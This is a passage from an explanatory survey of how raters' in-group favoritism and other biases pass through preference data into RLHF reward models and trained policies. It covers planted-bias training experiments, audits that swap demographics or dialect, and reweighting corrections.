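The same arrangement could change what a reward model learns about groups. If independent raters judge every question about the course, 70 percent of them favor A regardless of who asks, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.37 in A's favor. If residents rate the answers to their own questions, each rater leans by 1 toward the district the question came from. When the prompt reveals the user's district, the reward model can learn a gap of 1 in that district's favor. Balancing the number of raters from A and B wouldn't remove this favoritism, because each group judges different prompts.

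### Where the assumptions fail

The 70/30 calculation assumes that the model has no input that distinguishes one rater from another. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a policy can then absorb only a bias common to all raters. But prompts can contain clues such as dialect, place names or a stated occupation. If raters with different biases tend to judge different kinds of prompts, the model can learn to favor different groups in different conversations.

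It also assumes that each rater's lean stays the same from prompt to prompt. But people may favor their district over another and still judge their own neighbors harshly. Their lean may also depend on current events. Israeli judges showed more ethnic bias where there had been more terrorism. If local tension doubled every lean in the 70/30 pool, the A answer would win 65 percent of the votes and the learned gap would rise from 0.37 to 0.63, even though both sides grew more biased by the same amount.

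*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* models a rater's scores as depending on their current state, such as how distressed they are by the work. If these states vary independently around a stable average, they mostly add noise, which collecting more votes reduces. If one state is common for a long time and pushes judgments in a consistent direction, its effect remains however many votes the developer collects. Shared working conditions can also make raters err together, so a thousand votes contain less information than a thousand independent ones would. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and doesn't measure it in real raters.

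The factor $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$ describes perfect optimization. Developers may stop training early, and the models Ferrara and colleagues trained moved strongly in the predicted direction but not quite as far as the formula implies. A real reward model must also infer from the text whom an answer benefits. It may miss some cases, which would weaken the bias, or learn a cruder rule that spreads the bias to other topics. For example, a model that has learned to reward mentions of district A might also reward them in answers about bus routes, even though no rater compared such answers.

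## Training experiments with planted rater bias

Nobody knows exactly how biased a real pool of raters is, so it is hard to measure how much of their bias a model learns. Researchers can get around this by simulating raters with planted biases, training a model on the simulated votes, and comparing the model's behavior with those biases. These experiments test how bias passes from votes to a trained model.

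### Answers signed with names

Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer's quality. They added a signature, such as "Emily Miller" or "Greg Miller", to the end of most answers. The 89 first names come from earlier research on bias, and each signals both a gender and a race (black or white). In some pairs of the resulting dataset, Signed-UltraFeedback, both answers have the same name or no name, so they differ only in quality. In others, the same answer appears twice under different names. In the rest, both the answers and the names differ.

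Sixty simulated raters, in three classes of 20, supplied four votes per pair. A rater's log-odds of choosing an answer depended on its lead in GPT-4's scores plus the rater's own bias toward the names. A bias of 1 counted as much as a two-point lead on GPT-4's ten-point scale. The average biases were:

| Rater class | Toward women's names | Toward black-coded names |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 2.62 |
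| B | 1.12 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| All raters | 1.00 | 1.13 |

The three classes lean the same way on gender, but class B leans slightly against the Black-coded names that the other two favor. These biases are strong compared with those of real judges.

The researchers prepared reference models that gave each kind of name a probability of about 0.5, then trained them on the votes with standard DPO. The models had 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, both small by current standards. The probability of a woman's name rose to 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.97 in the larger one, and the probability of a black-coded name rose to 0.99 in both.

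The votes were much less lopsided than that. When the two answers were identical except for the name, the woman's name won about 72 percent of the time and the black-coded name about 67 percent. At the penalty strength used here, $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy predicts even more amplification, with both probabilities above 99.9 percent.

### How the correction changes each vote

Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), estimates the raters' bias while it trains the policy. In ordinary DPO, the strength of a vote's push on the policy is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the lead in score that the policy already gives the winning answer. BA-DPO replaces this with

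$$\sigma(-u - b)$$

where $b$ is the estimated bias toward the winner's name. It is positive if only the winner carries the favored marker, negative if only the loser does, and zero if both or neither do.

Suppose 100 votes compare identical answers under two names, and the black-coded name wins 67 of them. At the start of training $u = 0$, so ordinary DPO gives every vote a weight of 0.5, and the policy shifts toward black-coded names because they have more votes. Once BA-DPO has learned a bias of 0.7, each of the 67 votes has a weight of 0.33 and each of the other 33 has a weight of 0.67. Each side's total weight is then about 22, so the policy doesn't shift toward either name. When both answers have the same name, votes keep their ordinary weight, so the policy can still learn which answers are better.

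BA-DPO can use one bias parameter for the whole pool, or a shared average plus an adjustment for each rater. The researchers compared both versions with two methods designed for disagreement among raters. Group-DRO gives more weight to whichever group of raters the model currently fits worst. EM-DPO sorts raters into types and trains a policy for each, and its companion method, MinMax-DPO, mixes the policies. The table shows the percentage of DPO's shift that each method removed, where 100 would mean a return to the reference model's rate.

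| Method | Women's names, small model | Black-coded names, small model | Women's names, 8B model | Black-coded names, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-DPO, one parameter | 89 | 81 | 95 | 93 |
| BA-DPO, average plus adjustments | 91 | 83 | 95 | 93 |
| Group-DRO | 8 | 11 | 4 | 18 |
| EM-DPO mixture | 9 | 61 | not run | not run |

BA-DPO did not detectably reduce answer quality. A separate reward model scored its answers, with signatures removed, about as highly as those from ordinary DPO. The corrected policies moved about two-thirds as far from the reference model as the ordinary DPO policies did. Results were similar for a third model, Mistral-7B, where BA-DPO removed 90 to 94 percent of the shift.

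Group-DRO did little because reweighting three classes that all favor women's names can't produce a neutral vote. The mixture method's results varied widely between runs, with margins of error of 33 points on the 61 percent figure and 24 points on the 9 percent figure. EM-DPO failed to find the three classes and put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into one type. The mixture's apparent success on race came from averaging in a policy with the opposite bias. Because the mixture picks one policy at random to answer each prompt, individual answers can be biased in opposite directions even when the average is balanced.

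The removal figures for BA-DPO describe the probabilities the model gives to names, but its sampled answers look less balanced. The reference model gives even probabilities to black-coded and white-coded names, yet 79 percent of its signed answers used a black-coded name. Many black-coded names share an opening, such as "La" or "Ta", which the usual sampling method keeps while dropping many white-coded names. Ferrara and colleagues therefore consider the probabilities more reliable. But users see sampled text, where the one-parameter version of BA-DPO still used black-coded names 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for ordinary DPO. By that measure, it removed only about two-fifths of the shift on race and two-thirds on gender.

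### Why one parameter does as well as sixty

Individual adjustments barely change the policy, because only the bias that the raters share can affect it. But the adjustments describe the raters well. They correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race, and they predicted new votes as accurately as the true biases did. The single parameter predicted class B's votes on race no better than chance. A developer could use the individual estimates to find raters who are much more biased than their colleagues.

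Giving each rater a separate parameter with no shared average works badly. Each parameter changes only when its own rater has voted on a relevant pair, so under plain gradient descent the average of 60 parameters moves 60 times more slowly than a shared one. The policy learns much of the bias while that average is still adjusting. When the researchers also assigned the votes to random raters, this version removed only 25 percent of the shift on gender and 14 percent on race.

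BA-DPO removed less of the race bias in the small model, and Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to the disagreement between classes. Class B's votes partly cancel the others, so the single parameter fitted to the pooled votes settled between 0.62 and 0.68, well below the raters' true average, which left some bias in the policy. Disagreement is probably not the whole explanation, because the version with individual adjustments can represent it and still shows the same eight-point shortfall (83 percent against 91). The names themselves may also matter. The small model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, breaks most black-coded names into two or three pieces and keeps nearly all white-coded ones whole.

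### Biases the developer has to name

BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that a developer declares in advance. When the researchers declared gender but not race, the probability of a black-coded name stayed at 0.99. The gender correction was also weaker, removing only 28 percent of the shift, because the policy concentrated its signatures on the names of black women. These names have both markers, so the uncorrected preference for black-coded names also favored female names.

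Other corrections can move a bias in a similar way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized long answers during training. The model's answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. They recommend checking the trained policy's outputs, including features that the correction didn't target.

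Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, propose a method that finds unwanted features without needing anyone to declare them. It infers the hidden factors behind a text and trains the reward model on those that reflect real preferences. They prove that these factors can be recovered under their assumptions about how the data arise. The proof depends heavily on those assumptions, because it's impossible to tell a shared bias from real quality using votes alone.

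Declaring an attribute also does not specify how often the model should show it. By default, BA-DPO returns the policy to roughly the reference model's rate, so any bias already in the reference model remains. A developer can choose a target rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues tested this on the small DPO model that signed almost everything with women's and black-coded names. Without using raters, they had it answer new prompts, made pairs of its answers that differed only in the name, and trained it toward an even split. The probability of a woman's name fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and that of a black-coded name fell from 0.99 to 0.47. An even split is an obvious target for names, but no target is as obvious for how often a chatbot should recommend giving more course places to district A.

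A name at the end of an answer is also a much simpler marker than a benefit to a group. A program can detect a signature, but to detect that "give priority to those who have waited longest" helps district B, it would need data on who has been waiting. The signature benefits nobody, and the simulated raters have no gender or race, so their votes represent a bias toward certain names, not loyalty to an in-group. The votes also follow the formula that BA-DPO assumes, so the experiment shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work for people whose bias changes from one prompt to the next.

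Ferrara and colleagues built their own corpus because they knew of no public preference dataset that both identifies its raters and has answers with gender- or race-coded markers. Researchers would need such a dataset to run the same test on real favoritism.

### Real raters, long answers and formatting

For a test with real people, the researchers used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 raters, some of them experts, judged 10,461 pairs of answers. The dataset has no social marker, so they declared length as the marker instead, counting an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. The longer answer won 73 percent of the votes on pairs that met this threshold.

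Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens, from 289 to 385, and the 8B model's by 68. BA-DPO removed 45 to 51 percent of the increase. Some of the remaining increase may be justified, because a longer answer is sometimes better and nobody knows the right length.

The researchers therefore also checked how well the policy's implicit scores predicted votes it hadn't trained on. A policy that has learned a bias toward length should predict votes better when the answers differ in length than when they don't. With ordinary DPO, the small model's accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on pairs that differed in length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less, and in the 8B model it reduced a gap of 9.5 points to between 3 and 5. However, in a closely related set of runs, the small model predicted votes on pairs of similar length only about 52 percent of the time, with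 or without the correction, so it had learned little about what these raters liked apart from length.

R-DPO, an earlier method that penalizes length directly, removed 77 to 89 percent of the added tokens but overcorrected, leaving the policy biased toward shorter answers. Group-DRO again made no real difference.

Answers with Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points, also won about 73 percent of the votes against answers without it. Yet ordinary DPO raised the small model's use of Markdown only from 58 to 62 percent, a change within the margin of error. The length and formatting biases were the same size in the votes but had very different effects on what the model wrote. One possible reason is that the answers differed in formatting in only 26 percent of the judgments, compared with 59 percent for length. The formatting bias still showed in the implicit scores, so a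 developer who looked only at the output could have missed it. BA-DPO removed nearly all of this bias in the small model and about half in the 8B model.

### Planted tastes and opinions

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) planted differences in taste among three groups of 20 simulated raters. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and the third technical answers. They then trained one simple reward model on 971 pooled comparisons. Its predictions matched the preferences of the best-served group 56.2 percent of the time and those of the worst-served group 40.3 percent of the time. Training separate reward models for clusters of similar raters raised overall agreement from 46.9 to 67.9 percent.

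Gopinadh and colleagues blame the pooled model's failure on a majority dominating the minorities, but their three groups were the same size. The pooled model's score of 46.9 percent is also worse than chance, so it served hardly anyone. The experiment is better evidence that incompatible tastes can leave a single reward model with little to learn than that large groups override small ones. It also did not train a policy.

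Opinion surveys are a more realistic source of disagreement. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) generated answers expressing different views on global issues, then built preference pairs in which each view was chosen in proportion to the share of people in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa who held it. They trained two small language models on these pairs with DPO. When the chosen answer expressed one of the most common views, the models increasingly scored it above the rejected answer. When it expressed one of the least common views, they scored it below the rejected answer, and the gap widened as training went on.

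In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes. In each preference pair, the winning answer argued for the option that the largest share of the group had chosen in a Pew survey. The researchers then tested the models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Before training, a model's preferred answer matched its own group's 29.1 percent of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised this to 40.6 percent, while matches with other groups' answers fell from 29.1 to 28.0 percent.

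That is a much weaker effect than the signatures had, even though each political group's model trained on about 28,000 pairs. A signature is one simple feature that recurs across thousands of answers, while a model has to infer a group's view on a new issue from its views on other issues. Favoritism toward district A could be as easy to learn as a signature if the answers that help A always mention it by name, but the bias may carry over less reliably to new questions if they help A indirectly, through a rule about need or waiting time.

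The same amount of training improved the match with women's answers about three times as much as the match with men's, and the improvement was larger for women in all four base models that Zhao and colleagues used. Equal numbers of preference pairs therefore don't guarantee groups equal influence. The pairs also leave out disagreement within a group, because only the group's most common answer is ever marked as preferred.

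*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes models trained on real raters' feedback on AI output. The models trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than those trained on men's.

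## Audits of trained reward models

Audits start with a finished reward model, often one whose developers never said who rated the answers, whereas the planted-bias experiments started with raters whose biases the researchers knew. The auditor runs chosen texts through the model and compares their scores. Some audits compare the highest-scoring answers with the opinions of demographic groups. Others keep the answer fixed and change the group named in the prompt, or keep the meaning fixed and change the dialect. Ferrara and colleagues showed that training absorbs a bias that raters share, so favoritism would skew the scores, but other causes can produce the same skew.

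### Comparing scores with people's opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, which record how 60 demographic groups answered. Each model scores every possible answer to a question, and a formula called softmax gives each answer a share proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. Elle compares these shares with the shares of a group's respondents who chose each answer. The resulting measure, alignment, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two match exactly.

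Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, a dataset in which some 1,500 people from around the world described themselves and rated chatbot answers, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the groups each model matched best were largely similar. On the American questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, reaching 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education.

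This doesn't necessarily mean the models share those people's views. Suppose a question has two answers, and one group splits evenly while another prefers the first answer by 90 to 10. A reward model that scores the first answer 0.2 higher gives shares of 55 and 45, so its alignment is 0.95 with the divided group and 0.65 with the other. If the gap is 2 instead, the shares are 88 and 12, and the alignments become 0.62 and 0.98, although the model still prefers the same answer. A reward model with small score differences will therefore look closest to groups whose members disagree. That could help explain why groups with extreme political views ranked low.

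Elle also tried to steer the models toward a particular group by adding to the prompt a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question answered with the group's name. The effects were tiny (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, respectively), and most models matched the target group better without steering. On a test of stereotypes, steering made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely. Most of the data come from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models might respond better to steering.

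Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine reward models with people's choices between answers rather than their survey opinions. For each pair of answers that a PRISM participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model ranked the same answer first as the participant did. For each of nine attributes, they then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. Depending on the model, the gap was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion and 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender.

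Religion divides people into more and smaller groups than gender does, which by chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups. One model's gap of 10.1 points between religious groups wasn't statistically significant. Careless ratings also lower a group's agreement with a reward model, whatever the model has learned.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with the reward model. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. Answers in a woman's voice averaged −5.47, in a man's −5.57 and in a non-binary person's −6.02. These differences reflect the reward model's preferences, but also how GPT-4o portrays each group and how well it writes in each role. Li and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the labeling workforce explains some of the patterns, but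 they had no data on who the labelers were.

They also retrained two small reward models to give equal scores to answers in different groups' voices. The average agreement gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. However, the second model's score on a standard test of chat answers fell from 91.6 to 81.8. Some loss is hard to avoid, since a useless model that gave every answer the same score would meet the equality target perfectly.

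Better reward models may be fairer without such retraining. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on expert-written text from the preprint server arXiv. They found significant differences between groups in every model, but the differences tended to be smaller in the top-performing models.

### Changing the person in the prompt

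An auditor can rule out differences in the writing by scoring the same answer under two versions of a prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used 1,737 pairs of prompts, such as requests for cooking instructions, that differed only in a person's race (black or white) or gender and should receive the same answer. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept those that mentioned neither race nor gender. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, then scored each remaining answer under both versions of the prompt.

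Identical answers scored 0.243 higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The white prompt gave the higher score in 69 percent of comparisons, and the male prompt in 74 percent. The size of the difference also depended on which prompt the answer was written for:

| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt | Average | Half the difference |
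|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The average is a constant preference for white and male prompts, and it has no effect on the kind of training Demir and colleagues used. Their method, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. Adding 0.24 to every answer's score under the white prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. Bradley-Terry training also doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

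Half the difference is a bonus that an answer receives under the prompt it was written for, and this does reach the policy. Take one answer written for a white user and one written for a black user. On average, the reward model's preference for the first over the second is 0.331 − 0.153, or about 0.18, larger under the white prompt. This is the same crossed comparison that reveals favoritism in raters, with prompts in place of raters. In the formula for the best policy, a shift of 0.18 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds between the two answers by about six. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so this figure is only an illustration.)

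Demir and colleagues started with a small language model already trained on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people. At first, its answers to the two versions of a prompt scored almost the same. After 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it was more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions about people differed more between groups. AI judges also found more stereotypes and unrequested comments about race or gender in its answers. The researchers' correction swaps words such as "he" and "she" so that both sets of answers can be scored under the same prompt, then penalizes any gap in the scores. With this correction, the bias still grew, but more slowly, and the model kept most of its gain in helpfulness.

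Reward models don't always favor white people and men in swap tests. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put the identity in the answer instead of the prompt by adding an opening such as "I am a woman." They trained reward models from seven language models on public data, including posts from Reddit forums, where upvotes take the place of raters' choices. One model, based on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum, preferred an answer that opened with "I am a woman" to the same answer without it 98.8 percent of the time. It preferred "woman" to "man" 90 percent of the time and "black" to "white" 79 percent of the time.

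The openings also affected which answer won when one was better than the other. The Llama model normally picked the better answer 79 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman." On a forum about workplace problems, accuracy fell to 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, when the better answer began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman."

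On data from Anthropic in which AI wrote the answers, the reward models scored answers without an opening highest and scored openings with "white" above those with "black". An answer from a chatbot that begins "I am a man" is odd, so part of this may be due to the strangeness of the text. Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect on accuracy, with little loss of performance, by training on three copies of each pair with randomly chosen openings.

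Language models may treat groups more equally when they can see both versions of a case. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had 14 language models divide $10,000 among people asking for money. When the requests openly differed only in race or gender, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the stories differed too, equal splits fell to 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender, and the gaps between groups were three to four times as large. The paper suggests that the equal splitting is specific to demographic comparisons, but in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), models also tied candidates who differed only in details such as a hobby. The models may therefore have been treating nearly identical cases alike, whatever the difference between them. Demir and colleagues avoided this problem because their reward model scored each answer separately, without a second version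 for comparison.

### Changing the dialect

Auditors can test for group bias without naming a group by using African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard benchmark in mainstream English and on a version that a rule-based program had translated into AAL. Every model was worse at picking the better answer in AAL, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

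Some of the errors would matter to users. One reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave AAL translations lower scores than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in AAL, and such scores would push a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Whether that is a harm is partly for those speakers to decide. The paper cites a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

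The results were quite different for AAL written by people. Six models gave the mainstream version higher scores, nine gave the AAL version higher scores, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts, and the auditors scored them without a prompt, so they were less like what reward models usually score. But the large effects in the first test could partly be a penalty for clumsy machine translation. On a second measure, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to human-written texts with more AAL features, which gives some support to the original finding.

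*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audited four image-scoring models by changing the skin tone of people in the pictures. The models penalized any change to the original pixels, whether it made skin lighter or darker, and this made them appear to prefer some skin tones. Auditors can check for this by making an edit of similar size that has nothing to do with the group. In a dialect audit, they could run the texts through a translation program that introduces a similar number of unusual spellings and constructions but doesn't imitate any group's speech.

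### "We are" and "They are"

Human feedback might also reduce favoritism that a language model already has. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models each complete about 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and about 1,000 beginning "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The study compares language models with and without preference training, but it doesn't test a reward model.

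Among the models that could complete the bare phrases, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". If 30 percent of the "They" sentences were positive, about 45 percent of the "We" sentences would be. The pattern was similar in the web text used to train such models, where the corresponding figures were 68 and 70 percent.

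Preference-tuned models generally showed less of both biases than base models (models before this tuning) from the same families. This counts against the assumption that human feedback always adds favoritism. Raters usually reward polite answers, and a more polite model insults out-groups less.

Chat models tend to repeat themselves when they see only "We are", so Hu and colleagues gave the preference-tuned models an instruction and a random sentence from the web as context. This weakens the comparison, because some of the apparent benefit of preference training could come from the prompt. In a few models that could handle both formats, changing the format had mixed effects, reducing both biases in one model and increasing both in another.

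In public records of real conversations, the odds of a positive sentence were 80 percent higher when a chatbot wrote "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 57 percent higher when it wrote "They are". The users' sentences had a similar positive bias (86 percent) but a much larger negative one (158 percent). This test wouldn't detect a model that speaks kindly of everyone but recommends more course places for one district than another.

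### Pretraining text or raters?

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on vast amounts of text, which contains group biases. Hu and colleagues trained several language models further on tweets by American partisans. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are"; afterward, they were 361 percent higher. The odds of a negative sentence went from 83 to 550 percent higher after "They are" than after "We are". A small model trained on the tweets without their positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences ended up with roughly its original level of bias. No rater took part in the training, so text alone can produce a strong bias toward "us".

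Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that such differences can survive preference training. They used ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized (d = 0.40 to 0.43). Even when the same developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model on the same preference data, the top answers were "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

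The underlying language models had the same leanings before they were turned into reward models. To see how long these leanings last, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then leveled off. On another, it took roughly 100,000 preferences to remove most of the gap, and a version based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both at that point. The test covers only one-word answers, and valuing achievement over relationships isn't the same as favoring a group. Still, the results show that two reward models can disagree about values even when the same people rated their training data.

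Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that language models with differing preferences about the identity openings became more alike after preference training on the same Reddit data. Before training, one strongly preferred "white" to "Hispanic", for example, and another had the opposite preference. Afterward, they all tended to favor "woman" and "black". Li and colleagues likewise found that two reward models built on the same Mistral base but trained on different preference data had quite different gaps between groups, such as 14.9 and 9.9 points for religion.

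These findings are compatible. A reward model may reflect its preference data on features where the data contain a strong signal, and retain the base model's leanings where the signal is weak. If so, auditors have to establish the source of each kind of bias separately.

Preference data can skew a reward model even when the raters are fair. Suppose most of the answers favoring district B came from a weaker chatbot. Fair raters would vote against them, and the reward model could learn to penalize help for B. The choice of prompts can have a similar effect if, for example, most questions about B concern crime. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender predicted image reward models' scores, in a pattern that mirrored real-world demographics. That pattern could arise because some kinds of pictures are more common than others, even if no rater favored any group.

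Auditors can check whether a reward model's skew was already present in the raters' votes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links reward models' preferences for features such as length and vagueness to imbalances between the winning and losing answers in their training data. Auditors could similarly count how often the answer that helps group A won, but they would need a record of who cast each vote to tell whether raters from group A were responsible.

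The strongest evidence would come from training separate reward models on the votes of A raters and B raters, using the same prompts and answers and starting from the same base model. Repeating this with a second base model would separate the two sources. With invented gaps in favor of the answer that helps A, the results might look like this:

| | Votes of A raters | Votes of B raters | Difference |
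|---|---|---|---|
| First base model | 1.05 | −0.20 | 1.25 |
| Second base model | 0.65 | −0.60 | 1.25 |

The difference of 0.40 between the rows comes from the base models, and the difference of 1.25 between the columns comes from the raters. Reward models trained on two random halves of the A raters would show how much difference to expect by chance. Like any comparison of two groups, the experiment would miss a bias that both groups share, and it couldn't rule out local knowledge as an explanation for the difference between them.

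Few datasets would allow even a limited test for in-group favoritism. *Rejected Dialects* notes that developers seldom document who rated the answers in reward datasets. PRISM records who its participants are, but they rated answers to their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' votes could come from the questions they asked.

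## Reweighting and other ways of combining ratings

A developer could defend using raters who favor their own group by comparing them to voters. People vote for what suits them, every vote counts the same, and many people accept the result as fair for that reason. If everyone affected by a chatbot's answers voted for their own interest, the total would count each person's interest once, and any correction would reduce somebody's influence. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) adopt a similar standard in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that the raters represent the population and look for the policy with the highest average reward across them.

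### Counting every interest equally

Suppose 7,000 people in district A and 3,000 in district B could use the job-training course. Switching from the answer that gives B 60 places to the one that gives A 60 places moves 20 places to A. Each A resident's chance of a place rises by 0.29 percentage points, and each B resident's chance falls by 0.67 points. If every place does the same amount of good, the gains and losses cancel, but a vote would still favor A by 70% to 30%.

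Preference votes can reflect people's interests better than a simple headcount, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If the raters' leans are proportional to their stakes, say 0.43 toward A and 1 toward B, the A answer wins 50.5 percent of the votes, close to the tie that equal interests call for. Stronger leans move the result further from a tie, even when their ratio stays the same. Leans of 1 and 2.33 give the A answer 53.8 percent, and a policy trained on that vote at $\beta = 0.1$ would choose it 82 percent of the time.

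The equal-interests argument therefore holds only if votes reflect how much people have at stake. In the original 70/30 pool they don't, since A raters favor their own group as strongly as B raters do but have less than half as much to gain. The pool must also match the people affected, and few developers can claim that theirs does. Finally, the argument applies only to questions about what people want, not to questions of fact such as whether B's training center closed last winter.

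Trained reward models also lose track of how divided the voters were. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found real disagreement about the better answer in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2, another public dataset. One reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings put the winner 1.57 points ahead when raters agreed and still 1.22 points ahead when they disagreed. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. (Most of the disagreements involved matters such as length or an unclear prompt, so they aren't evidence of group loyalty.)

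### What weights can and cannot fix

Reweighting is the simplest correction. To give each district half the influence in the 70/30 pool, a developer would count each A rating 0.71 times and each B rating 1.67 times. The two groups' opposing biases then cancel, so the weighted vote is tied and the reward gap disappears.

This works because both groups lean by 1. If B raters lean by only 0.5, they choose the A answer 37.8 percent of the time, while A raters choose it 73.1 percent of the time. With equal weights, the A answer then gets 55.4 percent of the vote. That leaves a gap of 0.22, which is enough for a policy at $\beta = 0.1$ to choose the A answer 90 percent of the time. Giving A raters 35 percent of the weight would close the gap, but nobody could work out that figure from the votes, because the votes would look the same if the A answer were really better by 0.25 and the groups were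 equally biased. In that case, the gap of 0.22 left by equal weights would be almost right.

Developers also have to decide what the weights should match. The equal-interests argument supports weighting by population, which would leave this pool at 70/30 if the city's residents are split that way. Weighting districts equally treats districts, rather than people, as deserving an equal say.

Reweighting cannot help a group that has no raters. It also cannot remove a bias that every group shares, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest group figures. If A raters choose an answer 70 percent of the time and B raters choose it 60 percent of the time, no weighting can bring the average down to 50 percent. This is why Group-DRO did so little in the experiment with signed answers.

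Weighting also costs precision. Kish's formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, estimates how many equally weighted ratings would carry the same information as a weighted set:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If A supplies 900 ratings and B supplies 100, each B rating needs nine times the weight of an A rating to give the districts equal influence. The formula gives $1{,}800^2/9{,}000 = 360$, so the 1,000 weighted ratings hold as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. For two groups weighted to parity, the fraction of the information that remains is $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ is one group's share of the ratings. That fraction is 84 percent for a 70/30 pool and 4 percent for a 99/1 pool.

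Training can amplify the error from lost precision just as it amplifies bias. With 360 effective ratings of one evenly matched pair, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.105. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of that size would make the policy choose one answer 74 percent of the time. A careless B rater also distorts the result nine times as much as a careless A rater.

### Protecting the worst-off group

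*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a policy by the group it serves worst. The paper first proves that, under its assumptions, using a single reward leaves a group with a shortfall at least proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the raters and $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from other groups'. The guaranteed shortfall is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

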